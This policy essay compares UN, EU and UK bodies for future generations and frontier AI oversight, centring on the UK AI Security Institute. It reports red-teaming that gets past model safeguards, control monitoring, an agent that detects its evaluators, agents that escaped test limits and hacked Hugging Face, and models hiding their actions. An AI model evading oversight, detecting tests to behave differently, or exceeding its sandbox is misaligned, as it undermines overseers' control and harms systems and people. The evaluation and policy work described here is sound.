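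Hale and colleagues thought an envoy would be too weak. They preferred a High Commissioner for Future Generations, with resources and standing like those of the UN's high commissioners for human rights and refugees. The commissioner would review major UN decisions and report where they neglected future people. Governments would also meet in a permanent forum. The UN could create this forum by repurposing the Trusteeship Council, a founding organ of the UN that oversaw decolonisation and stopped work in 1994.

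Two months later Guterres chose the envoy. He described the job in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023). The envoy would:

- speak for future generations in UN discussions;
- advise on the long-term effects of policies;
- help national bodies, such as the commissioner's office in Wales, to learn from one another;
- support governments that asked for help with long-term planning;
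- encourage the UN to make better use of foresight.

The envoy would run no programmes and could not compel anyone to act. Guterres mentioned extinction-level threats and badly managed technology, but in a long list of dangers that also included pollution and inequality.

He also claimed that there was "no trade-off" between meeting present needs and considering future ones. This probably helped to reassure poorer countries, which might fear that rich ones would use future generations as an excuse to spend less on development. But the claim is too optimistic for AI. In the invented licensing case, living people might accept the gamble at the expense of everyone who might come later, and an envoy for future generations is useful mainly when such conflicts arise.

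### What governments adopted

Existential risk disappeared early in the negotiations. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), dated 26 March, did not use the term or mention AI. Peace Child International's *Commentary on the Zero Draft* complained that most of the pledges, such as ending discrimination and providing health care, were desirable but had little to do with existential threats to future generations. That seems right, since a government could keep every promise on health care and still build a technology that killed its population.

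The early drafts at least connected the Declaration to the negotiations on AI. The zero draft included a promise to manage the risks of new technology as set out in the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations' *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) still had that reference, but its *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) did not. The negotiators may have thought it unnecessary because the Declaration and the Compact were both going to be annexes to the Pact for the Future. They also replaced a call for "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" technology with one for its responsible and ethical use. The third revision still included the aim of a world without nuclear weapons, but the final text does not.

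Support for the envoy weakened too. The zero draft would have encouraged Guterres to appoint one, and the second revision included an option to request that he do so. From the third revision onwards, governments only "take note" of his proposal, which in UN usage means neither approval nor disapproval.

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) in September 2024. The table compares it with the advocates' requests.

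| Requested by Hale and colleagues | In the adopted Declaration |
|---|---|
| A sustainable planet | A principle and a pledge, both of which mention climate change |
| Care with emerging technology, especially AI and biotechnology | A principle and a pledge, largely about sharing technology fairly, which name neither |
| Existential risk as a priority | No mention, only a general promise to prepare for "future global shocks" |
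| Long-term development | A principle and a pledge on poverty and growth |
| A High Commissioner | Takes note of the proposal for an envoy |
| A permanent forum, and a review of the principles about every 25 years | One high-level meeting to review progress |

The Declaration's ten principles and 13 pledges cover subjects as varied as migration, the role of families and the return of cultural property. Hale and colleagues had warned against this kind of list. It was predictable with 193 countries negotiating, since adding a country's favourite subject is an easy way to win its support.

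Advocates still saw progress. In CIVICUS Lens' *‘Civil society will help bring the UN Declaration on Future Generations to life’*, one called the text a significant victory, "imperfect as it may be". Governments agreed that future generations are people who do not exist yet, and promised to make more use of foresight and impact assessments. However, the new Declaration is weaker on extreme risk than the declaration on future generations they adopted in 1997 through UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. As Hale and colleagues note, the 1997 text warned of threats to "the very existence of humankind" and asked that technological progress should not endanger the human species.

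### An envoy without a budget

The World Future Council had pressed for a UN envoy for over a decade, according to The Ecologist's *Envoy for future generations* (2024), and the governments that supported the post included Germany, Namibia and the Netherlands. A few weeks after the summit, Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks".

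Guterres did not make the promised appointment. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025, and that the proposed UN budget for 2026 left it out. By July the Secretary-General's office had finished the terms of reference and a budget proposal, but the post still had no funding. The United Nations page that tracks the Declaration lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and its efficiency programme, UN80. Guterres does not appear to have appointed anyone since. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

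The post failed to get started even though the envoy would have had none of the powers that made the Israeli and Hungarian offices unpopular with politicians. A shortage of money is a simpler explanation than hostility to the idea.

Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks less visible work may prove just as important. The Secretary-General's office has been setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across the UN's agencies. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of governments pressing for the Declaration to have some effect. These steps could change how the agencies plan, but an official who takes on future generations on top of an existing job is easy to ignore. The General Assembly will review progress at its eighty-third session, which starts in September 2028.

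Even a well-funded envoy might not have spent much time on AI. Most of the post's supporters cared about the climate, and Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* asked in its headline what the post would mean for it. Like Walker in Wales, an envoy with a small staff would have found more allies, and more people to advise, on subjects that sustainability officials already knew.

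### The panel and the dialogue on AI

The Global Digital Compact, adopted on the same day as the Declaration, includes AI governance among its five objectives. Governments agreed in the Compact to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 set out how both would work.

The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. No more than two may come from the same country or organisation. They publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but may not recommend policies to governments, and their remit excludes military uses. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

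The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Participants can compare approaches and hear about the panel's work but cannot make binding rules.

The panel resembles the equivalent of the IPCC for new technology that Hale and colleagues requested in 2023. They had hoped to get it through the Declaration on Future Generations. Governments rejected most of what they wanted in the declaration, then created a similar body in the negotiations on digital technology.

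The early results are modest. The panel's November advice on using or adapting other countries' models should help small countries' governments plan their spending, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Guterres was still calling for a multilateral framework that month, so the dialogue had evidently not produced one, which is unsurprising after a single meeting.

The comparison with the IPCC is also limited because the panel has no right to inspect frontier models, and developers decide what outsiders learn about them. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. In the hypothetical licensing case, the panel might not publish anything within the regulator's 60-day deadline. Its earlier reports could still help, especially in a country with few experts of its own.

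Governments created bodies for AI and refused a post for future generations, but this doesn't necessarily mean they care only about AI, because the AI side could draw on existing resources. The UN already had an envoy for technology, and in the Compact, reproduced with the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), governments asked for a new office to take over that envoy's work and resources. The UN opened the office in January 2025. The envoy for future generations would have been a new expense when the UN was cutting costs.

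### An attempt to connect the two

The Declaration and the Compact are parts of the same Pact, but the adopted Declaration does not refer to the Compact. The Compact's closing paragraphs give several UN bodies roles in its follow-up, none of which is responsible for future generations. The General Assembly will review the Compact in its eighty-second session and the Declaration in its eighty-third, based on separate reports.

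The most direct proposal to connect the two annexes is in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a brief by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo published in April 2025 by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They found that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the two. They see foresight as the natural link because it can help officials make rules for a technology that changes faster than the law. They recommend methods such as backcasting, in which planners imagine a good outcome and work backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. Planners can also start from a disaster and work out how to prevent it.

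Yusuf and colleagues propose a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, companies and researchers would exchange ideas and support the scientific panel. They also propose an Earth Stewardship Initiative, which would turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum for global issues, including AI. It would consider the long-term effects of decisions and send its conclusions to the UN and to G20 summits.

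The network would be cheap. It could also do some good, because the panel summarises existing research and somebody needs to think about what might happen next. But like the envoy, it would depend on persuasion. Yusuf and colleagues saw the UN80 programme as a good opportunity to change the Trusteeship Council. Two months later the budget committee refused to fund the envoy, and the UN has since cited UN80 among the reasons for the delay.

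They also call AI a global public good that anyone online can use freely, which is roughly true of open-weight models but not of the leading closed ones. The risks they list include bias, job losses, cyberattacks and weapons, but not human extinction or the permanent loss of control over AI. A forum built on this analysis could easily have the same gap as the Declaration.

### The same division in Brussels

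In the European Union, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, handles both subjects. On 4 March 2026 it adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, as a contribution to the UN's Pact. The responsible commissioner, Glenn Micallef, also covers youth, culture and sport.

Tilbury describes three parts. The Commission promises to use foresight and impact assessments when it makes policy, including a "Youth Check" on how major proposals affect young people. It wants fairer access to education, jobs, housing and health care. It also wants to help declining regions, where children start with fewer chances. An index will track inequality between generations, and the Commission will report on progress in early 2028, to coincide with the UN's review.

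Tilbury's outline does not mention AI, even though she advises the Commission on AI in education, which suggests that AI is not a prominent part of the strategy. The promised foresight and impact assessments could still apply to AI, for example if the Commission proposed a new law on it. But housing and jobs mainly concern people who are already alive. Hale and colleagues had warned against treating young people and future generations as one group, because their needs differ. A check on how a policy affects 20-year-olds might not reveal a danger to people born in 2100.

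The Commission's AI Office answers to a different commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

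Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, about a thousand times the largest fine in Chile's bill.

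The Act also deals with extreme risk more directly than the Declaration on Future Generations. Its preamble mentions models that could copy themselves, escape human control or make biological weapons easier to build. The legislators came to these dangers by considering how products could harm people in Europe, and they did not appoint anyone to represent future generations.

In the licensing case, the company could release its model in the EU without a licence. But the AI Office could demand the test results, examine the model and have it withdrawn, even if the company was American. None of the future-generations bodies could do that. It is hard to predict whether the Office will use these powers against a large foreign developer, because it has had them for only a few months.

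The law also has gaps. It excludes defence and national security, and generally does not apply to research on a model before its release. A company could keep a dangerous model out of Europe and still use it at home to build the next one. If people lost control of that model in California, European rules on sales would not protect Europeans.

### Does AI need someone to speak for the long term?

The UN's experience is a good argument for handling AI and future generations separately. The Declaration's negotiators had to fit AI into a text that also covered families, migration and peace, and they ended up leaving it out. If the scientific panel had depended on that text, it might not exist. Specialists can also work faster when they do not have to agree on what people today owe future generations. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes the same skills whether the potential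 victims are alive today or not yet born.

Specialists usually answer the questions in their mandates. The UN panel summarises research, and the AI Office checks whether companies obey the Act. The Commission also wants Europe's own AI industry to grow, which will make it harder to restrict a profitable model. Neither the panel nor the Office has the specific job of questioning risks that living people would accept but future people would bear, and this is where a representative of future people would be most useful.

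The envoy that Guterres proposed would have been a poor choice for this role, because a single adviser with a small staff and a remit as wide as the Declaration's could not have challenged a developer's account of its own model. Keeping the two tracks separate therefore seems right for the technical work. The remaining gap is fairly narrow and could be filled without a merger or a new institution. The next Secretary-General has to report on the Declaration in 2028, and could ask the scientific panel to contribute a chapter on harms from AI that no later generation could undo. Micallef could ask the AI Office about the same harms before his own progress report, which is due a few months earlier. Either request would take very little effort, but nobody is currently responsible for making it, which may be the best remaining argument for an envoy.

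## The UK AI Security Institute as the specialist alternative

Britain began testing frontier models without waiting for a UN panel or a guardian of future generations. Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute during an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That mission does not mention future generations, so the institute is a useful test of how much specialists can do for them without a guardian.

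### A laboratory inside government

The institute receives £66 million a year and has priority use of public supercomputers. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that they include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many took a pay cut to join. Part of the appeal is probably the chance to work on unreleased models, which a commissioner's office could not offer.

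Developers give the institute some of their models before release. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards and tells the developer what worked so it can fix them. In 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Other staff work on control, which means keeping a model in check even if its aims conflict with ours. In one method, an AI monitor flags another system's suspicious behaviour for a human to audit.

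The institute published its first overview of two years of tests in December 2025. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. Safeguards had also improved, with the time the red team needed to find a general way around the safety rules rising from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. But the team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

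### What one evaluation involves

In a 2026 study, the institute measured how quickly dangerous abilities spread from closed models to open-weight ones. Researchers tested leading models of both kinds on cyber tasks to find which earlier closed models the open ones had caught up with. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute reports that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

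If a closed model is good at breaking into hospital networks, hospitals may have only about half a year to prepare before criminals can download a similar one. The result covers only cyber tasks, and the gap between closed and downloadable models could be different for biology.

A commissioner could quote this result but could not have produced it. Evaluators must design fair tests and also watch for models that work out who is testing them. In another experiment, the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and took steps to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research history. A model that can do this might behave better in a test than it would elsewhere.

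The institute can also publish quickly, whereas the Welsh commissioner's main report comes out once every four or five years. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Within about a week of the announcement, ministers cited the tests in an open letter to business leaders, according to the UK government. They wrote that AI's cyber capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight.

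### What the institute covers

Ministers set out the institute's priorities when they renamed it in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that staff would study the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and AI undermining human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The institute therefore focuses on the extreme risks that Walker's office has left out, and its remit excludes discrimination, one of his main worries about AI in Wales.

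The institute's published research areas do not mention future generations either, but some of its work matters a great deal to them. Westminster Brief reports that in January 2026 a member of the Lords quoted the institute's warning that AI could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Every later generation would live with an irreversible loss of control, so researchers who prevent it would protect future people whether or not they intended to.

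The institute's scientists study such risks but do not decide which ones are worth taking, and the December overview made no policy recommendations.

### Access by invitation

Companies decide whether to let the institute test their closed models before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the institute early access, although similar American organisations received it. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and the company had not explained why when ITPro published the report. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from the institute.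 A few weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The EU's AI Office can demand access that the British institute has to request. Having to ask may also affect what the institute says in public. It had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by an earlier Mythos model. There is no evidence that this account influenced Anthropic's decision, but evaluators have a reason to soften their published findings if they need the company's permission for further tests.

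The institute does not need permission to test open-weight models. Its study suggests that if developers denied it access to their models, it could examine comparable cyber abilities in an open model four to seven months later. Those tests would still help hospitals and banks prepare, but they would come too late to influence the original release.

### No law of its own

The institute has no statutory basis. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body and to consult on AI legislation, but by January 2026 it had published no bill, according to the House of Lords Library. Ministers can therefore rename the institute, change its priorities or close it without Parliament's approval.

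The government has already moved the institute once. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*, Cabinet Office, 2026). The institute is now closer to the Prime Minister, but it shares a department with the officials responsible for increasing the civil service's use of AI. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Losing staff matters more for a laboratory than for most offices, because its value depends on a small number of people who could earn far more elsewhere.

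Walker's office and duties, by contrast, are set by statute, so a Welsh minister who disliked his views on data centres could not change his role just by giving a speech.

### The letter of November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave its most important warning so far on 29 November, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read part of the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

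The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

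Burnham responded the same day by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. The Budget had also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

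The response included no new powers over developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The bill he promised to pass would tighten cybersecurity in essential services and data centres, but Downing Street did not mention a law on frontier models. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, said Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The compact will also be hard to negotiate, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

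### Did ministers need a guardian?

The letter, which involved no commissioner, assembly or envoy, is good evidence that specialists can get long-term dangers onto a prime minister's agenda by themselves. Two days after the hearing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, as Lynch reports in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. None of the future-generations bodies in the earlier cases drew that kind of attention to AI.

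But circumstances helped. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Britain was also about to take over the G20 presidency and needed a theme. And the danger was close enough to threaten current voters. The episode fits Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments have reasons to prevent catastrophes even if they ignore future generations, but it shows little about how governments would respond to a danger sixty years away.

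Ministers had also heard similar warnings before. In December 2025 the institute reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. When the peer raised irreversible loss of control a month later, the government answered that existing regulators would deal with AI, using the institute's findings. The evidence became stronger during 2026, which partly explains why Burnham reacted differently. Still, for most of that year nobody outside government had the specific job of asking what ministers had done about the first warning.

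In December 2026 the government's response still fell well short of what some politicians wanted. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, called for a global pause on superintelligent AI, Burnham replied that ministers would "begin the conversation" at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What advocates for future generations asked for

Some groups that speak for future generations have worked on AI policy without waiting for an official guardian. Good Ancestors Policy (2023), an Australian charity that works to reduce existential risk, made a submission to a New South Wales inquiry into AI in October 2023, about two weeks before Britain launched its institute.

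The charity asked for a national laboratory for AI safety, which the state would use to check and monitor the AI systems in use in the country. It also wanted the police to have better forecasting capabilities. They would refer any danger they foresaw but could not handle to regulators, who would have to act. Specialists in biosecurity and counter-terrorism would spend time working with the officials responsible for AI. The charity wanted developers to be liable for harm from unpredictable systems, and the state to block new frontier models until their developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was very unlikely.

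The summary of its recommendations asks for technical staff and binding rules but not a commissioner for future generations, even though the organisation was founded partly to protect people not yet born. This is one submission from one charity, and a state inquiry into AI was an odd place to propose an office with such a general remit. But the choice suggests that the charity thought government lacked expertise more than anything else.

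LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a British opinion piece, also appealed to voters of the future. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with the specialist AI Security Institute as the regulator. That would give the institute the powers it lacks, but companies may be less frank with people who can fine them, and the institute would have to judge whether its own enforcement was working.

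### Specialists find the risk, and someone else follows it up

The police proposal suggests a division of labour in which specialists would identify a danger and report it to the people able to act, and an independent office would check whether those people acted. The office would be a modest version of Ord's third line of defence, because it would leave the technical assessment to the institute.

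When the institute's directors concluded that a risk was serious, they could send the warning to ministers and to the office at the same time. Ministers would have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to say what they would do, who was responsible and when it would be finished, or to explain why they would do nothing. The office would publish the answer and report to Parliament when the deadline passed. The table applies this procedure to promises that British ministers have already made.

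| Promise | Due | What the office could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Make the institute a statutory body | No date, promised in January 2025 | Where is the bill? |
| Publish details of new international standards | Before the Miami summit in December 2026 | Did they appear, and which developers follow them? |
| Spend £500 million on testing, cyber defence and public services | No date given | How much went to testing frontier models? |
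| Work with developers on independent evaluation | No date given | Which models did companies withhold? |
| Agree a G20 compact | November 2027 | Does it bind anyone? |

A competent civil servant could pursue all these questions without knowing how to evaluate a model. The office would add its own question of whether a decision risks harm that later generations could not undo. In the invented licensing case, the institute could test the dangerous model within the 60 days if the company or the law allowed it. The office would then read the results and ask the regulator to explain publicly why the new medicines justified the remaining risk of extinction. The regulator might still approve the model, but it would have to address that question.

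At £2 million a year, the figure Bird gave for his commission, the office would cost the equivalent of about 3% of the institute's budget. The cost would stay this low only if the office did not hire its own evaluators. They would be expensive, and ministers could exploit any disagreement between their results and the institute's.

Duplication is a more serious objection, because Parliament already does some of this work. In September 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan. She asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough and what reporting rules applied to such incidents, and gave him two weeks to reply (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A new office would repeat much of this, but it could follow issues more persistently,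 since MPs have many other subjects and elections change the committee's membership. A few permanent staff attached to the committee might achieve most of the same benefit more simply.

Some critics likewise thought in 2023 that the institute would duplicate companies' own work, according to Eastern Eye. Its tests have since found AI systems attempting cyberattacks and hiding their actions without being told to. Outside testing was useful because the companies had an interest in the results. Ministers have a similar interest when they report on their own promises, and their expert advisers can too. Onwurah's letter also asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, could chair a public research agency while working for Anthropic. An office that did not need AI specialists could recruit people with fewer ties to the industry.

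Secrecy would limit what the office could check. The institute handles commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Developers that already hesitate to share models would hesitate more if a second body could read the test data. The office should therefore receive the warning and the government's reply, but not the data behind them. A few staff with security clearance could read classified replies. The office could still publish how many warnings ministers had received, answered and left overdue, since those numbers would not help an attacker.

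The harder problem is that the office could follow up only the warnings it knew about. Burnham chose to read the November letter aloud and asked the institute to publish it, but another prime minister might keep a similar letter private. To prevent that, a law would have to require the institute's directors to send serious warnings to the office as well, and protect the directors if ministers objected.
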